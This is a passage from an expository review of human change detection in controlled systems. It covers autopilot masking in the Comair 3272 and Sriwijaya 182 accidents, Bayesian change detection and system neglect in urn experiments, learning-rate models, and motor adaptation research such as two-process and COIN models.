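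Workload is one explanation. Flying a blind approach by hand leaves little time to check other instruments, and stronger winds increased both the pilots' workload and their detection times. However, Ephrath and Curry found that the pilot's role affected detection beyond its effect on workload. Wickens and Kessel also gave their participants a side task, in which they had to keep an unstable dot centred with the other hand. The harder version of this task made detection worse in both roles. Participants caught 35% of changes when steering and 52% when monitoring, but they were still faster when steering. A blind landing may demand more than this side task did.

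The kind of fault probably matters more. In the landing experiment, the aircraft's dynamics never changed. The fault was in the guidance, and when it affected the course, the guidance was off by about 1.25 degrees after 100 seconds. A pilot flying by hand followed a flight director, a marker on the main display that shows the attitude needed to stay on the path. If the flight director is wrong, she can follow it perfectly and still drift off course. She can't detect the fault from the way the aircraft handles, because it still responds normally to her movements. Similarly, if the target mark on the water tank's gauge slowly shifted, the operator couldn't detect the shift by turning the valve.

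Wickens and Kessel reconcile the conflicting results in much the same way. Steering helps the operator detect a fault that changes how they have to steer. Otherwise, it only takes attention away from the instruments that would reveal the fault. The engineer W. B. Rouse added in 1981 that the workload must also be low enough for the operator to use the evidence that steering provides.

### How a fixed autopilot hides a change

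The experiments with cursors used sudden changes that the autopilot could not handle well. When a change is gradual, even a simple autopilot can correct most of its effect. Suppose a controller sets the village tank's valve to five turns, plus half a turn for each centimetre that the level is below target. Limescale then reduces the effect of each turn from 2 cm a minute to 1.6. The level stops falling at 2.5 cm below target, with the valve open 6.25 turns. The operator could easily overlook such a small drop, but she would see the change if she looked at the valve.

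Masking is compensation by automation that hides a change in the system from the operator. It lasts only while the controller has room to compensate. If the valve opens no further than eight turns, and limescale builds up over months until each turn adds only 1.2 cm a minute, the level starts to sink even with the valve fully open. If the operator then takes over and returns the valve to its usual five turns, the level will fall by 4 cm a minute, and she will face the full effect of the limescale at once.

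### Comair flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop with 29 people on board, was descending towards Detroit on autopilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), concludes that a thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the aircraft. The pilots may not have been able to see it. When air traffic control told them to slow to 150 knots, they accepted but did not extend the flaps. Extended flaps would have allowed the aircraft to fly more slowly before stalling.

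At a weight of 24,000 pounds, the published stall speed with the flaps retracted was 114 knots. In a level turn, the stall speed rises with the bank angle φ:

stall speed in the turn = 114 / √(cos φ)

At a bank of 23°, this is about 119 knots. Flight 3272 began to go out of control at about 155 knots, so the ice had reduced the margin by about 36 knots.

At 15:54:10, the aircraft was banked 23° in a left turn requested by air traffic control. The control wheel began moving right, against the turn, but the left bank kept steepening. Fourteen seconds later, the wheel was about 18° to the right and the bank had passed 45° to the left. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, an account by the US aviation regulator, states that the autopilot then disconnected automatically. In less than two seconds, the wheel moved to 19° left and the aircraft rolled to about 140°, well past vertical. The aircraft crashed,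 killing everyone on board.

For those 14 seconds, the wheel's position was evidence that the aircraft no longer responded normally. A pilot flying by hand would have made the correction herself and probably wondered why a left turn needed more and more right wheel. The two pilots could see the wheel, but the cockpit recording contains no intelligible remark about it. The captain commented on the low speed indicator about three seconds before the autopilot disconnected.

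The NTSB named the FAA's failures, rather than masking, as the main cause. It said the FAA had set inadequate certification standards for flight in icing, had not ensured that airlines adopted an approved deicing procedure, and had not required adequate minimum speeds. It listed the crew's decision to fly slowly with the flaps retracted and Comair's unclear guidance on speeds as contributing factors. Its recommendations covered the use of the autopilot in icing, among other safety issues. It also wanted pilots of modern turboprops to switch on the inflatable deicing boots on the wings as soon as they entered icing conditions, rather than wait for ice to build up.

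In guidance for small aircraft that van den Eijkel quotes, the FAA warns that an autopilot may mask "tactile cues" of a change in handling, and advises pilots to consider flying by hand when any ice is visible. This advice might not have helped the crew of flight 3272, who may have had no visible ice to go by. A rule that applied on entering icing conditions would have covered them, because they had already switched on the heating for the windshield and propellers.

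### Icing and engine failure in a simulator

Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested whether hand flying makes pilots notice ice sooner. Twenty professional pilots flew a simulated twin-engine Piper Seneca in a moving simulator and called out anything unusual. In one scenario, ice gradually made the elevator less effective and the nose tended to rise. The autopilot countered this by moving the control column forward, until the column reached its limit after 92 seconds and the aircraft began to stall. In the other scenario, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. Each pilot flew both scenarios once by hand and once on autopilot, with other flights in between.

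| | Flying by hand | On autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice the engine failure | 20.8 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Average time to notice the ice | 69.8 seconds | 77.7 seconds |
| Pilots who noticed the ice only as the aircraft stalled | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The engine failure results fit the explanation of the earlier conflict. Pilots flying by hand mostly noticed that the aircraft was rolling and turning and that they had to correct it. With the autopilot on, most noticed a falling reading on an engine gauge, perhaps because they had more time to look at it. Pilots noticed the failure about equally quickly from either kind of evidence.

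The pilots who flew by hand noticed the ice about eight seconds sooner on average, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). They should have had a clear advantage, because no gauge showed the ice. Two of them noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall, apparently because they had been correcting the nose without thinking about it. Wickens and Kessel found the same weakness in people who steered. Others noticed that they had to keep trimming the nose down, and some then stopped trimming and released the column to see what the aircraft would do, which was easy to try when flying by hand.

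Of the 20 pilots on autopilot, the 13 who kept their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than the other seven. Only two of the 13 noticed it as late as the stall, compared with six of the seven. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may also have been more attentive in general. But the difference is large, and 12 pilots said the column's movement had alerted them. Pilots of some newer aircraft would not get this cue, because their controls do not move with the autopilot's inputs.

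Noticing a problem was also easier than working out what it was. All the pilots correctly diagnosed the engine failure, but only six named ice as a plausible cause of the other problem. Many suspected a trim fault, a jammed elevator or a shift in the cargo. The simulated Seneca had no trim indicator, which made the diagnosis harder, and few of the pilots normally flew such an aircraft.

Van den Eijkel and colleagues also cite a 1998 experiment on automated driving by Desmond, Hancock and Monette, which gave results similar to those of the tracking studies. A driver in an automated car may have even weaker evidence than these pilots did if the steering wheel does not show how hard the automation is working.

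A moving control can also mislead a pilot who looks at it only after something has gone wrong. Van den Eijkel describes the loss of Sriwijaya Air flight 182 in 2021, in which one engine's thrust fell while the autopilot was trying to hold a right turn. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to compensate, but the aircraft slowly rolled left. When an alarm warned of the steep bank, the crew appear to have inferred from the wheel's position that the aircraft was banking too far to the right. The pilot steered hard left, and the aircraft rolled onto its back.

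## Telling a changed system from a noisy one

A pilot who has to push the nose down more often than usual may be flying through gusts, or ice may be forming on the wings. She can't tell which from a single unusual correction. If she adjusts her technique after every gust, she will keep changing habits that work, but if she dismisses the effects of ice as turbulence, she will keep her old habits too long. How strongly she should react depends on how often the aircraft's response changes and how much her corrections vary when it hasn't changed.

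Psychologists have mostly studied this problem in tasks that don't involve controlling a system. They show people a sequence of coloured balls, numbers or rewards and ask whether it still comes from the same source. In such simple tasks, they can compare people's answers with the best possible ones, which follow from Bayes' rule.

### How far one reading should change a belief

Suppose the operator of the village tank checks the level every hour. If limescale has clogged the valve, the level is low at 80% of checks. If the valve is sound, noise makes the level low at 20% of checks. A sound valve has a 5% chance of clogging between two checks, and a clogged valve stays clogged.

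Let p be the probability, after the last check, that the valve has clogged. Let h be the chance that it clogs between checks, and let L be the number of times more likely a low reading is with a clogged valve than with a sound one. After a low reading, the operator should update p in two steps:

p′ = p + (1 − p) · h
new odds = L · p′ / (1 − p′)

The first step accounts for the chance that the valve has clogged since the last check, and the second accounts for the reading. If the operator starts certain that the valve is sound, p′ is 0.05 and the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. A low reading multiplies the odds by L, which is 80/20, or 4. This raises them to 0.21, a probability of 0.17 that the valve is clogged.

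With a worse gauge that is right only 60% of the time, L falls to 1.5, and the same three low readings mean much less:

| | First low reading | Second in a row | Third in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge right 80% of the time | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Gauge right 60% of the time | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

With the worse gauge, the operator needs five low readings in a row before a clogged valve becomes the more likely explanation. How often valves clog matters just as much as the quality of the gauge. After one low reading from the better gauge, the probability of a clogged valve is 0.08 if the valve has a 2% chance of clogging between checks, and 0.50 if it has a 20% chance.

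### Massey and Wu's urns

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) tested how closely people follow this rule. A computer drew from an urn of mostly red balls and could switch once, at any time, to an urn of mostly blue balls. After each draw, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened.

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each saw 18 sequences of ten balls. The main colour made up 60%, 75% or 90% of an urn, and the chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, giving 12 conditions. The screen showed these numbers throughout, so participants had all the information they needed to apply the rule. After each sequence, they learned whether and when the computer had switched, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

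If the first ball was blue, the correct probability of a switch was 0.03 in the most stable and noisy condition and 0.69 in the most unstable and clear one. Participants also reacted differently across conditions, but the difference was too small. After a blue ball in the unstable, clear condition, they typically raised their estimate by 12 percentage points when they should have raised it by 23. In the stable, noisy condition, they raised it by 2 points instead of 6.

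On this measure, participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, and the shortfall was largest in the most unstable and clear one. By itself, this is weak evidence of a special difficulty with unstable systems. Someone who made half of every correct revision would also fall furthest short where the correct revision was largest. Massey and Wu therefore fitted a version of the Bayesian rule in which people could misjudge both the chance of a switch and the strength of the evidence. In the terms of the rule above, the results are roughly these:

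| | What the screen showed | What the estimates implied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch before the first draw | 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 3%, 6%, 7%, 10% |
| L for a blue ball | 1.5, 3, 9 | 2.1, 2.8, 5.5 |

Participants treated the stable systems as less stable than they were and the unstable ones as more stable. They also gave too much weight to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people react mainly to the signal and only secondarily to the system that produced it. The account predicts more overreaction in stable, noisy settings and more underreaction in unstable, clear ones, but not whether people overreact or underreact overall.

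The idea comes from the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who studied judgements about sources that do not change. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and you have to work out which side. Four heads in five tosses look more convincing than 32 heads in 60. The second result is better evidence, though, because heads lead by four instead of three. People notice how striking a result is and pay too little attention to how reliable it is.

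### Testing the account

Random mistakes could produce a similar pattern. If the correct answer is close to 1, for example, someone can hardly guess too high. Massey and Wu addressed this in a second experiment with 32 students, using sequences with nearly the same correct answer in different systems. One sequence was three red balls followed by three blue ones, from a noisy system with a 5% chance of a switch. Another mixed four red balls with two blue ones, ended on red, and came from a clearer system with a 15% chance. The correct probability was about 0.41 for both. Students generally gave higher estimates when the balls suggested a switch than when the evidence lay in the system. For 29 of the 32 students, most comparisons between systems went in the predicted direction.

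In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They changed their predictions after 16.1% of draws, compared with 11.3% for an ideal predictor, so this time they overreacted overall. Massey and Wu also calculated the true probability of a switch when each student first predicted blue. An ideal predictor waits until this probability exceeds 0.5. The students first predicted blue at an average probability of 0.11 in the most stable and noisy condition, and 0.90 in the most unstable and clear one. This contrast somewhat exaggerates the bias, because a single blue ball in the clear condition raises the probability from about 0.2 to about 0.75. Even an ideal predictor would therefore have first predicted blue at an average probability well above 0.5 in that condition.

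Later work has supported the main finding. In 2011, Mirko Kremer, Brent Moritz and Enno Siemsen asked people to forecast demand from past figures. The forecasters overreacted to their errors when the underlying demand was fairly stable and underreacted when it was unstable. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports that the system-neglect model also described 30 people's probability estimates well when fitted to each person separately.

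It is less clear how much the bias matters outside the laboratory. A plant operator isn't told the chance that a valve will clog in the next hour, and she can learn it only slowly from experience. If she has seen no clog in 100 checks, she can conclude only that the chance per check is probably below 3%. With so much uncertainty, she has good reason to assume a moderate rate, and people may carry that habit into experiments that show them the numbers. Practice does not quickly remove the bias. In the first urn experiment, it was strongest in the first quarter of the session but remained afterwards, and preliminary studies in which people stayed with one system throughout found only slight improvement.

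### Learning rates

An operator often has to estimate a quantity, such as how much water the village uses, rather than choose between two possibilities. The simplest model of how people do this is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observation − old estimate)

If the operator expects the village to draw 10 cm a minute and observes 13 cm, a learning rate of 0.1 moves her estimate to 10.3 cm and a learning rate of 0.9 moves it to 12.7 cm. A lower rate averages out more of the noise but makes her estimate slower to follow real changes.

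If demand drifts a little every minute, there is a best constant learning rate, which depends only on the ratio of the drift to the noise:

| Typical drift per minute | Noise in each observation | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm | 1 cm | 0.10 |
| 1 cm | 2 cm | 0.39 |
| 1 cm | 1 cm | 0.62 |
| 2 cm | 1 cm | 0.83 |

Someone who used a learning rate of 0.5 in every case would show system neglect, overreacting in the first two and underreacting in the last two.

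People adjust their learning rates to some extent. In 2007, Timothy Behrens and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two options. In a stable phase, one option was correct on 75% of trials throughout. In a volatile phase, one option was correct on 80% of trials, but the options swapped every 30 or 40 trials. People learned faster from each outcome in the volatile phase. The outcomes were about equally noisy in both phases, so people were probably responding to the swaps.

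When changes are sudden, no constant learning rate works well. The operator should learn quickly just after a change and then more and more slowly as observations accumulate. Matthew Nassar and colleagues proposed a simple approximation to the ideal calculation in 2010:

learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω) / (r + 1)

Here Ω is the probability that a change has just happened, and r is the number of observations since the previous change. When Ω is 1, the learning rate is 1 and the operator discards her old estimate. When Ω is 0, she gives each new observation the same weight as each earlier one.

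Suppose she has nine observations since the last change, with noise of 1 cm. Demand has a 10% chance of changing each minute, to any value between 0 and 30 cm. The size of her next error then determines how much she should learn from it:

| Error | Probability of a change | Learning rate | Change in her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.1 cm |
| 2 cm | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.3 cm |
| 3 cm | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.5 cm |
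| 4 cm | 0.97 | 0.97 | 3.9 cm |

With noise of 2.5 cm instead of 1 cm, an error of 3 cm should change her estimate by only 0.4 cm.

The same calculation suggests that the best limit for the tracking-error rule van Ham and colleagues tested also depends on how often the system changes. If the chance of a change is 10% each minute, a change is as likely as not when the error reaches 3.1 standard deviations; if the chance is 0.1%, the error must reach 4.3. Every run in their experiment included a change, so a limit fitted to those runs may be too low for a pilot whose aircraft's dynamics almost never change.

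*Environmental dynamics shape human learning* reports two experiments that compared sudden changes with gradual drift. People adapted their learning to the kind of change, but they often left their prediction unchanged, a learning rate of zero. A reviewer of the paper objected that an ideal learner would hardly ever do this. The lowest ideal learning rates in these tasks were about 0.2 with sudden changes and 0.5 with drift. The reviewer suspected that people were using a rule of thumb, such as ignoring small errors. This would save effort, but people would take longer to notice a slow drift.

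People can also learn which learning rate suits a particular place. In a game described in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, participants fished for crabs at six locations around an island, visiting each for only two to ten trials at a time. The locations differed in how much the crabs' average position varied between visits and how widely the crabs scattered around it, so some called for faster learning than others. Participants adjusted their learning rate during a visit and gradually came to start each visit with a rate that suited the location. These results are more encouraging than those of the urn experiments, perhaps because people experienced the differences instead of reading them as percentages.

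### Volatility and noise can look alike

Noise and changes in the system both make outcomes more variable. People should learn faster from each error when the system changes by larger amounts or more often, and more slowly when noise increases. A person who sees only that outcomes have become more variable therefore does not know which way to adjust.

Suppose demand drifts by about 2 cm a minute in one village, where the noise is 1 cm, and by 1 cm a minute in another, where the noise is about 1.6 cm. In both, the operator's readings typically differ by 2.4 cm from one minute to the next, but the best learning rate is 0.83 in the first village and 0.46 in the second.

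She can tell the villages apart by what happens after a jump. The next reading tends to fall back if noise caused the jump, and to stay near the new value if demand has changed. The correlation between successive changes is −0.17 in the first village and −0.42 in the second. About 60 readings are enough to distinguish the two if the noise and the rate of drift stay constant. If she wrongly assumes that the noise is constant, she will attribute any extra variation to demand and give new readings more weight just when they have become less reliable.

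Some physiological evidence suggests that people distinguish a changed system from a noisy one. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* cites studies in which people's pupils were larger when conditions changed often, and one in which they were smaller when outcomes were noisy. But pupils also respond to surprise. Bond, Dunovan and colleagues looked for pupil responses linked to changes in how people made decisions and found none (*Dynamic decision policy reconfiguration under outcome uncertainty*).

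Bond and colleagues varied the two kinds of uncertainty separately in their main experiment. Twenty-four people chose between two boxes, one of which paid out more often, and the boxes occasionally swapped roles. Participants chose the better box less often when swaps were more frequent and when the boxes' chances of paying out were closer together. The researchers then calculated what an ideal observer would have believed. Its belief in the better box dropped after a swap and took six to eight trials to recover. When the boxes were harder to tell apart, its estimate of change rose less at swaps but was higher on average over the session. Noise therefore makes real changes harder to detect and can make it seem that the system has changed when it hasn't, even to someone who reasons well.

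### Changes for better and for worse

People may also respond differently to improvement and decline. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez tested this in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (2022). Their 525 participants made 100 choices between a safe option worth 250 points and a risky one worth either 500 or nothing. For one group, the chance of winning 500 fell steadily from 100% to almost zero. For another, it rose from 1% to 100%. The better choice changed halfway through for both groups.

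When the risky option got worse, people's choices closely followed its chances of winning. When it got better, many stayed with the safe option long after the halfway point. This happened even when the screen showed the results of both options after every choice, so it was not just because people who had given up on the risky option no longer saw its results. People who relied more on recent outcomes adapted better in either direction.

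This suggests that an operator may not notice when a control that used to work badly recovers, or at least may not use it again. The experiment is only indirect evidence about such cases, because the participants' choices did not affect the options.

### Controlling a noisy outcome

In a control task, each action affects the next state, so a mistaken reaction to noise can produce a real error that the person then has to correct. Osman and Speekenbrink (2012), in *Prediction and Control in a Dynamic Environment*, studied control under different amounts of noise. Usher, Tsetsos and colleagues (2014) later included the article in their collection *Dynamics of Decision Making*. The task was much like the one in the 2017 experiments by Osman and colleagues. Here the three inputs were hormones, and participants used them to bring a patient's neurotransmitter level down to a target. The level followed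 a fixed rule:

y(t) = y(t−1) + 0.65 · x₁(t) − 0.65 · x₂(t) + noise

Here x₁ and x₂ are the doses of the two hormones that had an effect. Osman and Speekenbrink call the task stable when the noise has a standard deviation of 4 and unstable when it is 16. The rule is the same in both versions, so the unstable version is noisier but still stationary.

The first experiment had 60 participants. Half of them, the Controllers, chose the doses for 40 trials. The other half, the Predictors, each watched the doses one Controller had chosen and predicted the results. Everyone then took two control tests of 20 trials each.

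More noise made both groups less accurate, even though the scores left out the random part of each trial's result. Someone who knew the rule could have scored perfectly at either noise level, but the rule is harder to learn under heavy noise. A dose of 50 units changes the level by 32.5, which is about eight standard deviations of the noise in the quieter version and about two in the noisier one.

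Controllers did better than Predictors in the first ten trials of the first test, but there was no reliable difference after that. Watching 40 trials seems to have given the Predictors no head start, since they began about as badly as the Controllers had in their own first ten trials. They caught up quickly once they could choose the doses themselves.

The second experiment used noise of 8 and added questions about the system. The abstract lists 28 participants, but the methods section describes two groups of 15. People who had practised control predicted the results of given doses about as well as those who had practised prediction. Practice at control carried over to prediction more readily than the reverse. Similarly, Kessel and Wickens found that steering helped later monitoring more than monitoring helped later steering.

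Seeing results less often might help people who overreact to noise, but two experiments found opposite effects. Osman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lurie and Swaminathan in which people ordered stock for a shop. Those who saw the results of every order changed their orders more often and did worse than those who saw results less often. In Osman and colleagues' own control task, however, people did worse when they saw the outcome only on every fifth trial. This is probably because errors in that task carry over from one trial to the next, so they grow while the controller waits for more results.

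Uncertainty may affect how people describe their strategy more than the strategy itself. Osman, Glass and Hola (2015), in *Approaches to Learning to Control Dynamic Uncertainty*, compared a highly uncertain control task with a moderately uncertain one. After initially exploring, people in the highly uncertain task more often reported relying on actions they already thought were good. A model fitted to their choices showed no such difference between the groups.

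### Cues whose meaning changes

*Learning in a changing environment* (Speekenbrink and Shanks, 2010) reports three experiments in which people predicted an outcome from several cues, as a doctor might predict an illness from symptoms. The relation between the cues and the outcome changed during the task, sometimes abruptly and sometimes gradually. This corresponds to a change in the tank's parameters θ, because the same cues come to predict different outcomes.

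Speekenbrink and Shanks found that people responded to both abrupt and gradual changes and could describe what they had learned fairly well. They found no evidence that people used different methods for the two. This is compatible with the finding that people adapt their learning to the kind of change. With the delta rule, for example, a person could use one method throughout and still learn faster after a large error, without first deciding whether the change was abrupt or gradual.

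The participants only made predictions, which did not affect the outcome. A controller who misreads a changed cue acts on the mistake, and must then work out how much of the next error comes from the change and how much from her own action.

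## Learning and relearning forces that act on the arm

In reaching experiments, researchers can measure what a person has learned separately from the errors they make. The participant holds the handle of a small robot and moves it to targets on a screen. The robot can push on the hand, so familiar muscle commands produce an unfamiliar movement. It can also keep the hand on a straight path and record the sideways force the person applies to counter an expected push. These experiments give the most detailed evidence of what people retain from dynamics they have experienced before.

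### Bent paths and after-effects

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, had eight people make 10 cm reaches in eight directions. The robot's push depended on the velocity of the hand (v, in metres per second):

force along x = −10.1 · v_x − 11.2 · v_y
force along y = −11.2 · v_x + 11.1 · v_y

When the hand moved right at 0.5 m/s, the robot pushed against the motion with about 5 newtons and perpendicular to it with about 5.6, a combined force roughly equal to the weight of three-quarters of a kilogram. The robot applied no force when the hand was still, so participants could not tell before a reach whether it would push.

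At first, the hand veered off course, stopped and then hooked back towards the target. With practice, the paths straightened in all eight people, although nobody had told them to move in a straight line. On a few randomly chosen practice reaches, the robot did not push, and the paths bent the other way, roughly mirroring the first bent paths. These after-effects grew over the 1,000 practice reaches.

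A person could also straighten her path by tensing opposing muscles to stiffen her arm, but a stiff arm would still move straight when the push disappeared. An after-effect means the muscles were producing a specific counterforce to a push that never came, so researchers treat it as evidence of an internal model. When Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi simulated an arm whose controller had learned the force, its paths bent much as the participants' had. After-effects also appeared in a part of the workspace where the participants had never felt the force, so they had learned more than a list of forces for particular positions. By the end, many said they were "not feeling" the force any more.

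Huang, Gillespie and Kuo, in *Investigation of motor adaptation to movement versus object parameters*, found further evidence against simple stiffening. Ten people turned a handle to follow a swinging target, and the handle's inertia sometimes rose or fell by about half of its lower value. Errors increased on average after both rises and drops in inertia, although the increase after a drop was not statistically reliable by itself. Over the next five seconds, people recovered more slowly from a change in inertia than from a change in the target's speed. Huang and colleagues suggest that people can reuse what they know about the handle when only the target changes, but have to probe the handle again when its inertia changes.

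It is less certain what people learn when they adapt to a force. Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, found that the mirror symmetry between early paths and after-effects was absent or much weaker than computational models predict. They propose that people behave as if aiming at shifted targets, rather than changing the commands for reaching a given target. On either account, people learn something specific to the force.

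### A fast process and a slow one

Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, explain this learning as the sum of two processes that run at the same time. With the parameters they fitted to 14 people, the model is:

fast(n+1) = 0.59 · fast(n) + 0.21 · e(n)
slow(n+1) = 0.992 · slow(n) + 0.02 · e(n)
e(n) = f(n) − [fast(n) + slow(n)]

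Here n counts reaches, and f is the force, which is 1 for the original push, −1 for the reversed push and 0 for no push. The sum of the two processes is the share of the push that the person compensates for, and e is the error that remains. After each reach, the fast process gains 21% of the error but loses 41% of what it held. The slow process gains only 2% of the error but loses less than 1% of what it held.

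The participants practised with a push in one direction for about 130 reaches and then met the reversed push for 15. After that, the robot held their hands within 0.6 mm of a straight line, so they made almost no error. Starting from zero, the model gives these rounded values:

| | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 reaches with the original push | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| After 130 reaches with the original push | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
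| After 3 reaches with the reversed push | −0.48 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| After 15 reaches with the reversed push | −0.43 | 0.24 | −0.19 |
| After 9 more reaches with no error | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The last two rows describe spontaneous recovery. When the errors stopped, the participants' sideways force was at first close to zero or slightly reversed. Over the next 10 to 20 reaches, they began to push against the original force again, although the robot had not brought it back, and then the push gradually faded. In the model, the fast process forgets the reversal within a few reaches, leaving the slow process, which still holds part of the original learning. The values in the table come from parameters fitted to this experiment, so their agreement with the data is not an independent test. However, the model had predicted spontaneous recovery with arbitrary parameters, and a single-process model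 cannot produce it.

The third row shows how savings can arise. After three reversed reaches, the total is back to almost zero. If the original push returns at this point, the model compensates for 43% of it after one reach and 65% after three, compared with 23% and 36% for a beginner. If the reversed push continues instead, the model compensates for only 17% of it after ten more reaches, whereas a beginner would compensate for 43%. Psychologists call this slower learning of an opposite change anterograde interference. Both effects occur because the slow process still holds 0.49. A person whose performance has returned to normal has therefore not necessarily unlearned the old dynamics.

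Two processes are probably too few to explain how people learn these forces. In the experiments in *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference*, the effects of different amounts of earlier practice lasted longer than a two-process model predicted, which may mean that even slower processes are involved. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* makes a similar point about skills such as skiing, which people practise for months or years.

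The model also does not account well for savings after a long period without the push. With the parameters above, about 200 ordinary reaches would reduce the slow process from 0.58 to less than 0.01, removing nearly all of the savings. Yet people can relearn faster even after extended practice under normal conditions, so they may have kept something other than the counterforce itself.

### Changes that last and changes that flip

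People may keep a higher learning rate. In the earlier choice experiments, the swaps that made people learn faster each lasted for dozens of trials, and learning from a change is useful only if the change is still there next time.

Gonzalez Castro, Hadjiosif and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Consistency Determines the Rate of Motor Adaptation*, tested this directly. They gave different groups pushes in different patterns, separated by ordinary reaches. To measure the learning rate, they held the hand on a straight line just before and just after the first push of a cycle, and calculated how much of the push the person had learned to counter from that one reach. All groups started at about 0.09. In the second half of training, the rates were far apart:

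| Pattern of pushes | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 20 pushes in a row | 0.303 |
| 7 pushes in a row | 0.191 |
| A single push | 0.058 |
| A push, then an opposite push | 0.015 |

The patterns with long runs of pushes also had more variable forces, so the variability, rather than the long runs, might have raised the learning rate. To test this, Gonzalez Castro and colleagues made the force vary randomly from reach to reach. The random forces were slightly more variable than those in the pattern with 20 pushes in a row, but the learning rate was only 0.044. Greater variability was instead associated with stronger corrections during the reach itself.

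They interpret the result with a simple formula:

learning rate = expected persistence × weight given to the new observation

If a new observation should get a weight of 0.5, a person should adjust by 45% of the error when persistence is 0.9 but only 5% when it is 0.1. When each push was followed by its opposite, persistence was negative, and an ideal learner would have prepared for a push in the other direction. The participants almost stopped learning from each push, but they did not learn to anticipate the reversal.

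Herzfeld, Vaswani and colleagues (2014), in *A Memory of Errors in Sensorimotor Learning*, also found that people learned more from an identical push after slowly changing forces than after rapidly changing ones. They propose that people store a separate learning rate for each kind of error:

new estimate = a · old estimate + η(e) · e

Here a is the share of the old estimate that the person retains, and η(e) is the learning rate for an error of size and direction e. If the next error has the same sign, the person should have corrected more, so η rises for errors similar to e; if it has the opposite sign, η falls for those errors.

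In one test, 16 people produced a force to match a target while the experimenters added perturbations. An 8-newton perturbation repeatedly reversed direction during one period, and a 4-newton perturbation came and went slowly during another. Afterward, the participants learned less than before from errors of +8 newtons and more from errors of −4 newtons. A single learning rate for the whole task cannot explain both changes.

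Herzfeld and colleagues then used the idea to predict when savings would occur. They rotated the direction of a cursor by 30°. People learned the rotation faster the second time if it had first been introduced suddenly, even after a long period with a normal cursor. They did not if it had been introduced gradually, presumably because they had never made the large errors that a sudden rotation causes. Practising the opposite rotation also helped if it ended suddenly, because its removal caused the same errors as the new rotation. When a short wait made these errors smaller, the benefit disappeared. A memory of the opposite correction cannot easily explain the benefit, because it should have slowed learning if it had any effect.

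More recent experiments question whether automatic adaptation works this way. *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation* reports that recent errors did not change how strongly people automatically responded to an error. In Avraham and Ivry (2025), *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation*, automatic adaptation was weaker the second time than the first. Participants used a mouse or trackpad to aim at a target, but the cursor always moved 15° to one side of it, wherever they aimed. They knew they could not control the cursor's direction and had been told to ignore it, but their movements still drifted the other way.

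Adaptation was weaker in the second round if participants had used a normal cursor in between, but not if the cursor had been hidden. Long experience with a normal cursor before the first round also weakened adaptation. Avraham and Ivry conclude that memories of the normal cursor interfere with relearning, and that savings in such tasks comes largely from other processes, such as recalling a deliberate strategy. Their experiments changed only what participants saw, so the result may not apply to forces on the arm.

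### Updating one model or recalling another

All the models so far treat learning as a change to what a person has stored. She may also have several internal models and have to decide which one applies. A review, *Structuring the World*, notes that people rarely know for certain when the context has changed, so they have to infer it. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, built this inference into a model of motor learning called COIN. A context is a situation with its own dynamics, and the model keeps a separate memory for each one. What the person does is a weighted average:

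output = sum over contexts of (probability of the context × response stored for it)

Suppose a person has one memory for ordinary reaching, which produces no counterforce, and another for a push to the left, which counters 80% of the push. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a push, she counters 8% of it. After one reach with the push, she may raise that probability to 70% and counter 56% on the next reach. Her behaviour has changed, but neither memory has. Heald and colleagues call this apparent learning, in contrast to proper learning, which creates or updates memories.

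In the COIN model, a person can respond to a change in dynamics in three ways. If the new dynamics are close to those she expects, she mainly updates the memory she is using. If they match another memory better, she recalls that one. If no memory fits well, she creates a new one. Under this model, the operator of the village tank would probably update her current memory as limescale slowly builds up, and recall a familiar one when the pressure drops in the evening. She might form a new memory after an abrupt pump failure. Several memories can change at once, each in proportion to the probability that its context applies.

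Heald and colleagues taught 24 people to associate a push in one direction with one target and the opposite push with another. The researchers then had them make a single reach and measured how much it changed their response for the first target. The response changed most when both the target and the push matched the first context, least when both matched the second, and by an intermediate amount when one matched each. People seem to have updated more than one memory at once.

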